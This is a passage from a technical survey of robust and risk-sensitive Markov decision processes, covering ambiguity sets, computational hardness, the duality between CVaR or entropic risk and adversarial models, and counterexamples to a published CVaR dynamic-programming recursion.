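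A set that links the two flights would give the right answer, but the state-by-state backup doesn't work with such sets, and no efficient general method is known to replace it. Even deciding whether the robust value of one fixed policy is below a given number is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which none is known.

Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, uses one of these problems: given n towns and a list of one-way roads, decide whether some round trip visits every town exactly once. In the proof, each town becomes a state. The agent has no choices, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town, where it starts. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town add up to 1, and the adversary must also make those on the roads into each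 town add up to 1, which couples the towns.

The adversary tries to keep the agent away from home. Under the coupling rule, the average time between visits home cannot exceed n steps. Variation in that time only helps the agent, because with discounting, arriving home early gains more than arriving equally late loses. The agent's expected return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), or about 1.54 for ten towns at γ = 0.9. The adversary can reach this minimum only if every trip home takes exactly n steps, which requires a tour through all the towns. Anyone who could compute the robust value quickly could therefore also tell quickly whether such a tour exists. Without the coupling rule, the adversary could look for a loop that avoids home, which is an easy problem.

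### L1, KL and Wasserstein sets

Designers usually build a rectangular set by taking all distributions within some distance of the nominal one. The choice of distance determines which probabilities the adversary can change. The table compares three distances on the three-state backup, where each radius is set so that the value falls from 8 to 6. The last column adds a fourth state, a crash worth −100, which has probability 0 under the nominal model.

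| Distance | Radius | A worst distribution | Value | Value with the crash state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 6 | −14 |
| KL | 0.149 | 0.467, 0.267, 0.267 | 6 | 6 |
| Wasserstein | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 6 | 6 or −17.75, depending on where the crash lies |

An L1 adversary can move 0.2 of probability to whichever state lowers the value most. If the crash state is available, the adversary moves all 0.2 there from the best state, which lowers the value by 0.2 × 110 = 22. Designers can prevent this by restricting the uncertainty set to distributions over a fixed list of next states, as Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*. If that list omits the crash state, the value stays at 6.

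The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)), uses probability ratios to measure how far p departs from the nominal distribution p̂. The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−βV(s′)) for some β > 0 and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table uses the β that halves a state's weight for every 5 points of value. The weights are then 0.175, 0.1 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities shown. A state with nominal probability 0 keeps probability 0, so the adversary can never give the crash state any probability, however large the radius. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, require every distribution in their sets to give probability 0 to whatever the reference distribution rules out, and they suggest KL as a natural choice for that reason.

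The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. It therefore requires a distance between states. In the table, the three original states lie in a row one unit apart, and the adversary lowers the agent's value by 5 points per unit of effort, whichever of these states it uses. If the crash is one unit beyond the worst state, moving probability to it takes little effort, and the value falls to −17.75. If the crash is 50 units from every other state, the adversary does more damage by moving probability among the original states, and the value stays at 6. This suits physical systems, where a model error is more likely to put a robot slightly off course than in another building, but a badly chosen distance can leave dangerous states out of the worst case.

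The distances also differ in how much computation a backup takes. L1 requires sorting the next states by value and shifting probability from the highest-value states to the lowest. KL requires a one-dimensional search over β. Wasserstein requires solving a transport problem for how much probability to move between each pair of states, so the problem's size grows with the square of the number of states.

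Repeated backups only approximate the solution. Asadi and colleagues study how to compute it exactly for a fixed discount factor and (s,a)-rectangular sets. They prove that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for L1 sets and for L∞ sets, which limit the largest change in any one probability. This means that the number of arithmetic operations grows as a polynomial in the number of states and actions, no matter how many digits the inputs have. For distances based on squares or higher whole-number powers, an exact method would also have to determine whether a sum of roots exceeds a given whole number. For square roots, this has been a well-known open problem since 1976. Euclidean distance is therefore harder to handle exactly than L1, although both are easy to approximate. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong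 and Ye, 2026) improves the bounds for L1 and L∞ sets and gives the first strongly polynomial bounds for Wasserstein sets.

### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

The term "distributionally robust MDP" is used for two different models. In one, the distribution of the next state, or of the random disturbance that determines it, is unknown. Bäuerle and Glauner use the term this way, for an agent that knows how its action and a disturbance combine to produce the next state but not how the disturbance is distributed. Apart from separating the known dynamics from the unknown disturbance distribution, this is the robust MDP described above, since transition probabilities are already a distribution.

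The other model goes up a level. It treats the transition probabilities as random quantities with their own distribution μ, and the set contains candidates for μ. The agent averages over the models that μ generates and takes the worst case only over μ:

max_π min_μ E_{P∼μ}[ E_P[R] ].

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor first presented this framework at a conference in 2010. The set can encode, for example, the mean and variance of an unknown parameter. They use nested confidence sets, each with a stated probability of containing the true model.

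Suppose, in the three-state backup, that the true distribution certainly lies within L1 distance 0.4 of the nominal one and has at least an even chance of lying within 0.1. The worst distribution in the smaller set shifts 0.05 of probability and has a value of 7.5. The worst μ puts half its weight on that distribution and half on the one with value 6, for an average of 6.75. A plain robust agent would ignore the information about the smaller set and use 6. Ou and Bi report that, under suitable assumptions, the problem reduces to an expectation over standard robust MDPs, so the extra layer need not make planning much harder.

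### Limiting how often the model deviates

Nested sets make the worst case less severe within a single step, but a rectangular set still allows the worst case to occur at every step. In a ten-step task where each step gives a reward of 10, 5 or 0 with the nominal probabilities of the three-state example, the nominal expected total is 80. The robust total is 60 because the adversary shifts 0.2 of probability at every step.

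That much bad luck may be extremely unlikely. Suppose each step relies on a separate estimate, and each estimate is independently exact with probability 0.9 and otherwise off by anything up to the full L1 distance of 0.4. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, and the chance that at most three are wrong is 98.7%. An agent that plans for three errors can count on an expected total of at least 74 with that probability, a far more useful figure than 60.

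Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Xu turned this idea into a model in 2012 under the title "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice". The environment may depart from its nominal parameters only a limited number of times. This couples the states, because a deviation in one place uses up an allowance that the adversary could have spent elsewhere, and Grand-Clément accordingly lists the model among the special classes of non-rectangular sets. It is nevertheless tractable if the agent can see when a deviation has occurred. The agent then adds the number k of deviations still allowed to its state, and each backup compares two cases:

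V_k(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ min[ Σ p̂(s′) V_k(s′), min_{p∈U(s,a)} Σ p(s′) V_{k−1}(s′) ] }.

In the first case, the nominal model holds and the allowance stays at k. In the second, the adversary uses one deviation. When k = 0, only the first case is possible. The allowance is an extra variable that serves much the same purpose as the running total that makes planning with CVaR possible. CVaR also corresponds to a budget on the adversary's changes, but of a different kind.

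A designer can set the limit k anywhere from 0, which gives the nominal agent, to the number of steps, which gives the fully robust one. The 98.7% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If one faulty sensor produced all ten estimates, they could easily be wrong together, and a limit of three would give false confidence.

### How much data a robust agent needs

The radius of the set is the other main control on caution, and when U represents sampling error, the data determine it. Asadi and colleagues note that designers obtain such sets from concentration bounds, which limit how far observed frequencies are likely to stray from true probabilities. Under a standard bound for L1 distance, the error exceeds x with probability at most (2^m − 2)exp(−nx²/2), where m is the number of possible next states and n is the number of observations. For three next states and 95% confidence, a radius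 of 0.4 requires 60 observations of the action. With 240 observations, the radius halves to 0.2 and the robust value rises from 6 to 7. Covering 1,000 state-action pairs at once with a radius of 0.4 and the same overall confidence requires 147 observations of each pair instead of 60, so the requirement per pair grows slowly with the number of pairs.

A designer may also want a set that never shrinks. If the agent trains in a simulator that differs from the real environment where it will act, more simulated data cannot remove the difference, so the radius should reflect how large the difference might be. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Laixi Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies how many simulator samples the agent needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy, compared with an ordinary one, assuming that it can sample any state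 and action it chooses.

Ordinary learning needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for S states, A actions and an error of ε. For robust learning with total-variation sets, where the distance is half the L1 distance, Shi and colleagues found a requirement on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²),

where σ is the radius. This is never more than ordinary learning needs and can be much less. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, which corresponds to an L1 radius of 0.4, it is 20 times smaller, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that the adversary can send a share σ of the probability to the worst state at every step. This limits how much better one starting point can be than another, and so leaves smaller differences to estimate. With sets based on the chi-squared divergence, which like KL compares ratios of probabilities, the robust problem can instead need far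 more data than the ordinary one. Robustness therefore has no fixed price in data. Even where it looks cheap, the samples buy accuracy about the worst-case value, which is a less ambitious target than the best return in the environment itself.

### Robust MDPs as games

For one large class of sets, the adversary is literally a player in a game. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) prove that (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs are equivalent to turn-based stochastic games, in which two players with opposite interests take turns and chance affects the outcome. Their result covers sets with finitely many corners, such as the L1 set in the three-state example.

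A robust MDP can be turned into a game by splitting each step in two. The agent chooses an action, and its opponent then chooses a corner of the set U(s,a), for instance the distribution 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Choosing among corners at random produces any other point of the set, so the opponent has exactly the same options as the adversary in the robust MDP. Because every step now takes two moves, a discount factor of γ becomes √γ per move. To turn a game into a robust MDP, each position where the opponent moves is made a state in which the agent has only a dummy action and the environment picks the distribution. A tag on the next state records the opponent's move, in case the reward depends on it.

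Earlier work reduced robust MDPs with expected rewards to games. The new result also reduces games to robust MDPs for reward objectives, and it preserves the whole distribution of returns up to a constant scale factor, so it holds for CVaR, entropic risk and the variance penalty as well as the mean.

Solving these robust MDPs is therefore at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm. This is compatible with the fast exact methods for L1 sets because those methods assume a fixed discount factor. Latha and colleagues treat the discount factor as part of the input, so it can be arbitrarily close to 1. Their bound also applies to total and long-run average rewards under all four objectives. If the agent cannot fully observe its state, the corresponding questions for total and average rewards over an unlimited horizon become undecidable, so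 no algorithm can answer all of them.

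## Proofs that risk aversion and robustness coincide

For several common objectives, a risk-sensitive agent, which treats its model as correct, and a robust agent, which allows for errors in the model, compute the same score. This is because giving a bad outcome extra weight in an average has the same effect as making that outcome more likely. As long as the weights are never negative and average to 1, the weighted average of returns under the nominal model is an ordinary expected return under a more pessimistic model. Proving an equivalence requires finding limits on an adversary's choice of weights that make the worst-case expected return equal to a given risk measure.

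The proofs fix a policy and show that the risk-averse and robust objectives give it the same score. Since this holds for every policy, the same policy is best under both.

### Exponential utility and the KL penalty

The adversary that corresponds to entropic risk may choose any distribution q over outcomes, but it pays a price for moving away from the nominal distribution p:

ρ(R) = min_q { E_q[R] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) }.

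The adversary minimizes the total, so the added KL term is a penalty for the adversary. Control theorists already knew this identity when *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) applied it to MDPs.

The proof is short. Let Z = E_p[exp(−βR)], and let q* be the distribution that multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−βR)/Z. Taking logarithms and averaging under any q gives KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) − βE_q[R] − ln Z, and therefore

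E_q[R] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) = −(1/β) ln Z + (1/β) KL(q‖q*).

The first term on the right is the entropic risk. The second is never negative and is zero only if q = q*, so q* is the adversary's best choice and the minimum equals the entropic risk.

Suppose a policy fails with probability 0.1, the return is −1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and β = ln 9, or about 2.2. Then exp(−βR) is 9 for a failure and 1 for a success, with an average of 1.8, so the entropic risk is −ln 1.8 / ln 9, or about −0.27. On the other side of the identity, the adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(−βR). Failure and success both get weight 0.9, so the probability of failure rises to 0.5. This lowers the expected return to −0.5, but the divergence of 0.51 adds back 0.51/2.2 = 0.23, which gives the same −0.27. If the adversary made failure certain, the expected return would fall to −1, but the divergence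 term would rise to 1.05, for a higher total of 0.05.

Osogami's paper weights the divergence by β instead of 1/β. This seems to be a slip, because with that weight the minimum in the example would be −0.12. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) uses the correct weight.

Since the entropic risk is a minimum over all q, it gives a lower bound on the expected return under each q: E_q[R] ≥ ρ(R) − (1/β) KL(q‖p). An agent with a good entropic score is therefore guaranteed an expected return that falls gradually as the true model moves away from the nominal one. If the true probability of failure is 0.3, the guaranteed expected return is −0.34 and the actual one is −0.3. A robust MDP's guarantee holds in full for every model inside the ambiguity set but doesn't cover models outside it. The entropic guarantee fails only if the true model allows outcomes that the nominal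 model rules out, because the divergence is then infinite.

The adversary's choice depends on the size of the loss. If a failure meant a loss of 2 instead of 1, the adversary would raise the probability of failure to 0.9. A given β therefore doesn't correspond to a KL set of fixed radius, which also helps explain why entropic risk depends so much on the scale of the rewards.

For runs of several steps, the divergence between two distributions over whole runs is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. With a finite number of steps and no discounting, Osogami obtains

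ρ(R) = min_P E_P[ Σ r_t + (1/β) Σ KL(P(·|s_t)‖P̂(·|s_t)) ],

where P̂ is the nominal model under the given policy. If the policy has two independent chances of failing, the adversary raises both probabilities to 0.5 and the score doubles to −0.54. The adversary doesn't need to know what happened earlier in the run, because past losses lower all its remaining options by the same amount.

With discounting, later rewards shrink but the penalty for changing a probability stays the same, so the adversary changes the probabilities less and less over time. This corresponds to the fading risk aversion in Jaquette's example. Zhang and colleagues warn that Osogami's result does not carry over to infinite-horizon discounted problems, and they consider it unclear whether exponential utility has a similar robust interpretation there. Porteus's nested objective does have a robust interpretation in that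 setting, because nesting discounts the penalties along with the rewards.

### The dual form of CVaR

The adversary for CVaR pays no price, but it faces a hard limit. It may multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor m of at most 1/α:

CVaR_α(R) = min_m { E_p[mR] : 0 ≤ m ≤ 1/α and E_p[m] = 1 }.

Researchers call this the dual form of CVaR, and it follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For any threshold η and any permitted m,

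E_p[mR] = η − E_p[m(η − R)] ≥ η − (1/α) E_p[(η − R)⁺].

The inequality holds because m is at most 1/α for returns below η, while returns above η can only raise the left-hand side. The right-hand side equals CVaR at the η that maximizes it, so the adversary cannot push the expected return below CVaR. It reaches this bound by multiplying the probability of the worst α share of outcomes by 1/α and removing the rest. For the earlier policy that returns −20, 0 or 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, an adversary at level 0.2 raises the probability of −20 to 0.5 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to 0, so the average is −10, as before.

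This identity makes CVaR robust over a set of models, but the nominal probabilities and α alone determine that set. CVaR and the robust objective can therefore lead to opposite choices, as in the example of the familiar gamble and the unfamiliar tool. At level 0.5, the CVaR adversary can double any probability. It raises the tool's failure rate from 0.1 to only 0.2, although the evidence allows rates of up to 0.7. It also makes the gamble lose every time, although the agent knows that the gamble is fair.

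The same argument works for every coherent risk measure. Bäuerle and Glauner cite the general theorem that, apart from a technical continuity condition, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst expected value over some set of distributions. Every distribution in the set must give zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under the nominal distribution. Entropic risk is not coherent, because it doesn't scale in proportion to the rewards, so its adversary needs a penalty instead of a set.

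In their paper on distributionally robust MDPs, Bäuerle and Glauner also work in the opposite direction, asking which ambiguity sets produce a familiar risk measure. They assume that the adversary may rearrange any permitted pattern of multipliers freely among the outcomes, and that one permitted pattern is more spread out than all the others. The worst case over such a set is a spectral risk measure, which averages the outcomes with weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best. CVaR is the special case with weight 1/α on the worst α share and 0 on the rest. Wasserstein sets don't satisfy the first condition, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions depends on how far apart the outcomes lie.

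### Iterated coherent risk and rectangular sets

An agent that applies a coherent risk measure ρ at every step gives a state the value

V(s) = r(s,a) + γρ(V(s′)),

where a is the action that its policy takes in s. By the general theorem, ρ(V(s′)) is the lowest expected value of V(s′) over some set U(s,a) of next-state distributions. Substituting that minimum for ρ turns the equation into the robust backup for the same policy. The two calculations start from the same values at the last step, so they also agree at every earlier step.

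Osogami proved in 2012 that risk aversion and robustness coincide for tasks of fixed length without discounting. For iterated CVaR, U(s,a) contains every distribution with p(s′) ≤ p̂(s′)/α for all next states s′. This limit applies to each state and action separately, so the set is rectangular. The theorem also gives iterated scores a clear meaning they otherwise lack, as expected returns under the worst model in a known set.

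Osogami regards sets of this form as inflexible, because the adversary removes the best outcomes altogether when α is small and can hardly change anything when α is large. He therefore extends the theorem to weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. A concave function g then limits the adversary, which can raise the total probability of the worst outcomes from a nominal t to at most g(t). For plain CVaR, g(t) is the smaller of t/α and 1. An equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at level 0.1 lets the adversary raise the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.55, whereas CVaR alone would let it make failure certain.

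The equality can fail for random policies under an older definition of iterated risk, the Markov risk measure, which applies ρ to the combined randomness of the policy and the environment. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that leads to a state worth 0 and one that leads to a state worth −1. With CVaR at level 0.5, the Markov risk measure gives −1, because its adversary can also change the odds of the coin toss. The adversary in a standard robust MDP controls only the environment, so the robust value is −0.5. Zhang and colleagues restore the equality by averaging over actions outside the risk measure. Their definition agrees with the Markov risk measure for deterministic policies. The two also give the same best achievable value if randomising never improves the score, as is the case with CVaR.

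In some problems the adversary always makes the same choice. Bäuerle and Glauner give the example of a wind farm whose owner announces in advance how much energy to deliver, stores any surplus in a battery and pays a penalty for a shortfall. More wind never hurts the owner. If, for every wind speed, the same plausible distribution gives the lowest chance of stronger wind, the adversary always chooses that distribution. The robust problem is then an ordinary MDP with a pessimistic wind forecast.

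### Static CVaR and a budget for the whole run

With a rectangular set, the worst can happen at every step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, looked for the restriction on the adversary that yields static CVaR. They let the adversary multiply the probability of the transition at step t by a factor δ_t, on the condition that for every possible run

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α.

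Their Proposition 1 holds that the lowest expected return within this budget equals CVaR_α(R).

The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the altered model gives each run its nominal probability times m = δ₁ × … × δ_T. The altered probabilities still add up to 1, so m averages to 1 under the nominal model, and the budget keeps m at or below 1/α. Therefore m satisfies the conditions in the dual form of CVaR, so no adversary within the budget can push the expected return below CVaR.

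For the two values to be equal, the reverse must also hold, so that any permitted multiplier m on whole runs splits into multipliers for single steps. It does if

δ_t = E[m | first t transitions] / E[m | first t − 1 transitions],

because all the intermediate terms cancel in the product. But this δ_t depends on the whole history, while Chow and colleagues define δ_t as a function of the current and next state only. Their proof treats the two kinds of adversary as interchangeable, and they are not.

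Suppose an agent tosses two fair coins and loses 1 for each tails. Its state before the second toss is the same whatever the result of the first. At α = 0.75, the tail consists of every run except the one without a loss, so CVaR is −4/3. The adversary's budget is 4/3. A memoryless adversary must treat the second coin the same after heads as after tails. Its best option is to raise the chance of tails to 2/3 for one coin and leave the other fair, which gives an expected return of −7/6.

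An adversary with memory can do more damage. It raises the first coin's chance of tails to 2/3. If the first toss is tails, it leaves the second coin fair, and otherwise it makes tails certain. The expected loss is 2/3 × 3/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 4/3, which equals the CVaR. The run of heads then tails stays within the budget because its multipliers, 2/3 and 2, have a product of 4/3.

The adversary therefore needs some memory, but if the agent's policy depends only on the current state, the adversary has to remember only how much of its budget remains. In the coin example, nothing remains after tails. After heads, the budget has grown to (4/3)/(2/3) = 2, exactly enough to make tails certain on a fair coin. Chow and colleagues use a recursion by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler that tracks this budget as a changing CVaR level. A transition with multiplier δ changes the level from α to αδ, here from 0.75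 to 1 after tails and to 0.5 after heads. The recursion is sound for evaluating a fixed policy, but the planning algorithm that Chow and colleagues built on it can fail.

The guarantee that an agent would want from the proposition still holds despite the gap in the proof, though it may be more pessimistic than necessary. An adversary with memory can copy any memoryless one, so CVaR is never higher than the worst expected return that a memoryless adversary can cause.

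### One budget or a fresh limit at every step

A policy with two independent steps, each with a 0.1 chance of losing 1, has an expected return of −0.2. It loses twice with probability 0.01 and exactly once with probability 0.18. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs therefore consists of a 0.01 probability of losing 2 and a 0.09 probability of losing 1, so static CVaR is −(0.02 + 0.09)/0.1 = −1.1.

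In the robust interpretation, the adversary has a budget of 10. It uses all of it on one step, raising the chance of a loss there from 0.1 to 1, and has to leave the other step at 0.1. Splitting the budget equally would be much less effective, because a factor of √10 at each step raises both probabilities to only 0.32 and the expected loss to 0.63. Under iterated CVaR, the adversary has a new limit of 10 at each step, so it makes both losses certain and the score is −2. The multipliers for the run with two losses then have a product of 100, which static CVaR would allow only at level 0.01. The difference between static and iterated CVaR grows with the number of steps, as in the earlier example of ten even bets.

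The same difference can arise within one step if the immediate reward is random too. Osogami shows that an adversary with separate limits for the reward and the next state corresponds to an agent that applies its risk measure twice, first to the reward alone and then to the total. If the reward and the next state each have an independent 0.1 chance of lowering the total by 1, applying CVaR twice gives −2, while applying it once to the sum again gives −1.1.

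Chow and colleagues compare their budget with the "lightning" model of Mannor, Mebel and Xu, which limits how many times the environment can deviate. For the two-step policy, allowing one deviation with a multiplier of up to 10 also gives −1.1. The two limits are not equivalent in general, because the CVaR adversary can regain budget by making a favourable transition less likely, as it does with heads in the coin example. In that example, a lightning adversary that may deviate once, with a multiplier of up to 4/3, can lower the value only to −7/6.

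Chow and colleagues present CVaR as a single way to handle both chance and model error, and support this with an experiment on a grid with misplaced obstacles. Their budget suits large errors that affect few steps better than small errors that affect every step. Suppose the true chance of a loss is 0.11 at every step instead of 0.1. Each loss then has a multiplier of 1.1, and a run of 25 losses has a multiplier of 10.8, which exceeds the budget of 10. Proposition 1 therefore gives no guarantee at α = 0.1 for tasks of 25 steps or more, even though the error is small and such a run almost never happens. The rectangular set covers this error for tasks of any length, but only by also covering models in which every step fails.

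### Soft robust MDPs

The KL penalty and the hard limits are both special cases of the soft robust MDP of Zhang and colleagues. In this model the adversary may choose any transition probabilities P, and it pays a penalty D that depends on how far they are from the nominal ones:

max_π min_P E_P[ Σ γᵗ ( r_t + γD(P(·|s_t,a_t), P̂(·|s_t,a_t)) ) ].

If D is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, this is an ordinary robust MDP. If D is the KL divergence divided by β, this is Porteus's nested entropic objective.

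The equivalence covers all convex risk measures. These are like coherent measures, except that they don't have to scale with the rewards. A duality theorem from mathematical finance assigns each of them a penalty D such that

ρ(V) = min_q { E_q[V] + D(q,p) }.

As with coherent measures, substituting this expression for ρ at every step turns the risk-sensitive backup into the soft robust one, and induction backwards from the last step proves that all the values agree. For tasks that never end, Zhang and colleagues stop the calculation after h steps and let h grow. With rewards between 0 and 1, the omitted steps contribute at most about γʰ/(1 − γ), because the adversary can always return to the nominal model without penalty. They also show that there is a worst-case model that stays the same throughout the run and an optimal policy that is deterministic.

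The equivalence makes some calculations easier. With a KL penalty, an agent can compute the logarithm of an average at each backup instead of searching for the worst distribution. Zhang and colleagues also prove that gradient ascent reaches the best policy if the agent knows the exact gradient, stores a separate probability for every state and action, and has a positive chance of visiting every state. In practice, the agent would have to estimate the gradient using data from the nominal model, although the gradient formula averages over runs of the worst-case model.

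A second obstacle is the amount of data required. Zhang and colleagues bound the data needed by their algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset with a KL penalty. The bound is proportional to the square of exp(β/(1 − γ))/β, which is smallest at β = 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by about 660,000. They do not know whether the exponential growth comes from their proof or from the problem itself, but they cite results in similar settings that suggest it is unavoidable.

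### Uncertain rewards and regularised policies

So far the adversary has mostly changed transition probabilities. If it changes rewards instead, the equivalent objective is a penalty on the policy. Suppose that in some state the agent takes action a with probability π(a), that its estimate of the reward is r̂(a), and that the true reward is r̂(a) + e(a). The errors for all actions in that state together satisfy Σ e(a)² ≤ ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst expected reward is

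Σ π(a) r̂(a) − ε √(Σ π(a)²).

The square root is 1 for a deterministic policy and smallest for a policy that chooses all actions equally often. With two actions, estimated rewards of 1 and 0.9, and ε = 0.5, always taking the better action gives a worst-case expected reward of 0.5, while choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives 0.60. Mixing helps because the adversary has to divide its limited error between the two actions. If each action had its own separate error of up to ε, every policy's worst case would be ε below its estimated reward, and the agent would have no reason to mix.

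Regularisation adds a term to the objective that depends only on the policy, and reinforcement learning researchers often use it to keep an agent exploring. *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) showed that regularised MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs with uncertain rewards. The most common regulariser is an entropy bonus, −τ Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is largest when the agent chooses all actions equally often. Apart from a constant, it corresponds to an adversary that may choose any reward errors e(a) for which the average of exp(−e(a)/τ) over the actions is at most 1. The adversary lowers the rewards of actions the agent takes often and raises those of actions it takes rarely.

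If transition probabilities are also uncertain, Derman and colleagues find that the penalty depends on the value function too. In the three-state backup with an L1 set, for example, the value fell from 8 to 6 because the adversary could move 0.2 of probability between states whose values differed by 10.

The result for uncertain rewards links robustness to randomised behaviour, not to risk aversion. The regularised agent still maximises an expected value, and the penalty on its policy does not depend on how much the returns vary.

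### Risk measures and their adversaries

The table lists the adversary that corresponds to each risk measure. The last column gives the score of the policy that takes two independent steps, each with a 0.1 chance of losing 1. The memory column assumes that the agent's policy depends only on the current state and that there is no discounting.

| Risk measure | What the adversary may do | Memory it needs | Score |
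|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Nothing | None | −0.2 |
| Entropic risk, β = ln 9 | Choose any probabilities and pay the KL divergence divided by β | None | −0.54 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | Multiply probabilities, with a product of at most 10 along each run | The remaining budget | −1.1 |
| Iterated average of the mean and CVaR, α = 0.1 | Raise the worst outcomes from a total probability of t to g(t) at every step | None | −1.1 |
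| Iterated CVaR, α = 0.1 | Multiply any probability by up to 10 at every step | None | −2 |
| Iterated convex risk measure | Choose any probabilities and pay the penalty D at every step | None | Depends on D |

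## Counterexamples to the shared algorithm

A widely adopted algorithm for finding the policy with the best static CVaR can give wrong answers, however fine its discretization. Chow and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2015. It uses the fact that static CVaR is the worst-case expected return against an adversary with a limited budget, and it solves the game against that adversary one state at a time. In 2023, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, by Jia Lin Hau and colleagues, demonstrated the error with a two-state example.

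### The risk-level recursion

The algorithm assigns a value V(s,y) to every state s and every risk level y between 0 and 1. This value is meant to be the best CVaR at level y that the agent can achieve from s. The algorithm computes it with a modified Bellman equation:

V(s,y) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ min_m Σ P(s′|s,a) m(s′) V(s′, y·m(s′)) }.

The level y starts at α and tracks the adversary's remaining budget. The adversary chooses the multipliers m(s′), which must lie between 0 and 1/y and average to 1 under the nominal model. A move to s′ then changes the level from y to y·m(s′).

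For a fixed policy, the level at a state is also the share of runs through that state that belong to the worst α share of all runs. If α is 0.1 and all of those worst runs pass through a state that 20% of runs visit, the level there is 0.5.

The method was attractive partly because the same grid of risk levels suits any problem. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the running-reward method has to track a quantity whose range depends on the rewards and the length of the task. A single computation also seemed to give the optimal policy for every starting state and risk level. Earlier CVaR algorithms guaranteed convergence only in the limit or only to a local optimum, while Chow and colleagues claimed error bounds relative to the best policy overall. They proved that each sweep shrinks the remaining error by the factor γ, and that the curvature of y·V(s,y) makes the adversary's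 problem easy to solve and keeps the interpolation error between grid points small.

Hau and colleagues list several papers that built on the result. One sped up the algorithm, another applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles, and a third extended it without proof to Bayes-adaptive planning, in which the agent plans using a probability distribution over possible models.

### A reported value that no policy achieves

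In the counterexample, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can choose a gamble that gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or a safe action that gives 0. In the second state, it has no choice and receives 10. The objective is CVaR at level 0.5.

An agent that always gambles in the first state gets −50 in 20% of runs, 10 in 50% and 100 in 30%. The worst half of its runs consists of all the losses and three fifths of the runs that return 10, so its CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. An agent that always plays safe gets 0 in the worst half of its runs, so its CVaR is 0. The CVaR of a mixture is never higher than that of its better component, so randomising between the actions doesn't help and the best achievable CVaR is 0.

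The recursion returns 4. At level 0.5, the adversary may double any probability, so it can give the first state any probability q from 0 to 1. The risk level in that state then becomes 0.5 × q/0.5 = q. At level q, the gamble has a CVaR of −50 if q is at most 0.4 and 100 − 60/q if q is larger. Weighting this by q and adding 10(1 − q) for the second state gives the scores below.

| Probability q of the first state | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | Lowest score |
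|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | −14 | 4 | 40 | −14 |
| Safe action | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action at each q | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 | 4 |

The scores change linearly between these columns, so the last column gives the true minimum of each row. The correct calculation takes each action's lowest score and picks the action for which it is highest, which gives 0. The recursion instead lets the agent pick the better action at each q before the adversary minimises, which gives 4.

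The correct value is max_π min_q, but the recursion computes min_q max_π. The order matters because the adversary's best attack depends on the action. Setting q = 0.4 hurts the gambler most, while q = 1 hurts the cautious agent most. In the recursion, the agent chooses its action after the adversary has committed to q, because the risk level in the first state reveals q. A real agent reaches the first state half the time and observes nothing there that reveals q.

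A minimum of maxima can never be smaller than the corresponding maximum of minima, so this error can only make the value too high, which is awkward for a method meant to protect against bad outcomes. A finer grid of levels does not help. Chow and colleagues proved that repeated sweeps converge to a unique solution, but that solution is not always the best CVaR.

Still, an incorrect value does not always lead to a bad choice. The adversary in the recursion chooses q = 0.6, where the two actions tie, so the agent may pick the safe one. Hau and colleagues therefore give a second example in which the recursion returns a worse policy. The agent again starts in either of two equally likely states, and the second now pays 200. In the first state, it has three actions. The safe one pays 0, and the moderate one pays −100 or 400 with equal probability. The published CVaR values are consistent with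 a bold third action that pays −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 with probability 0.75. The true CVaR of each choice, counting both starting states, is as follows.

| Action in the first state | Level 0.25 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Moderate | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| Bold | −200 | 0 | 133.3 |

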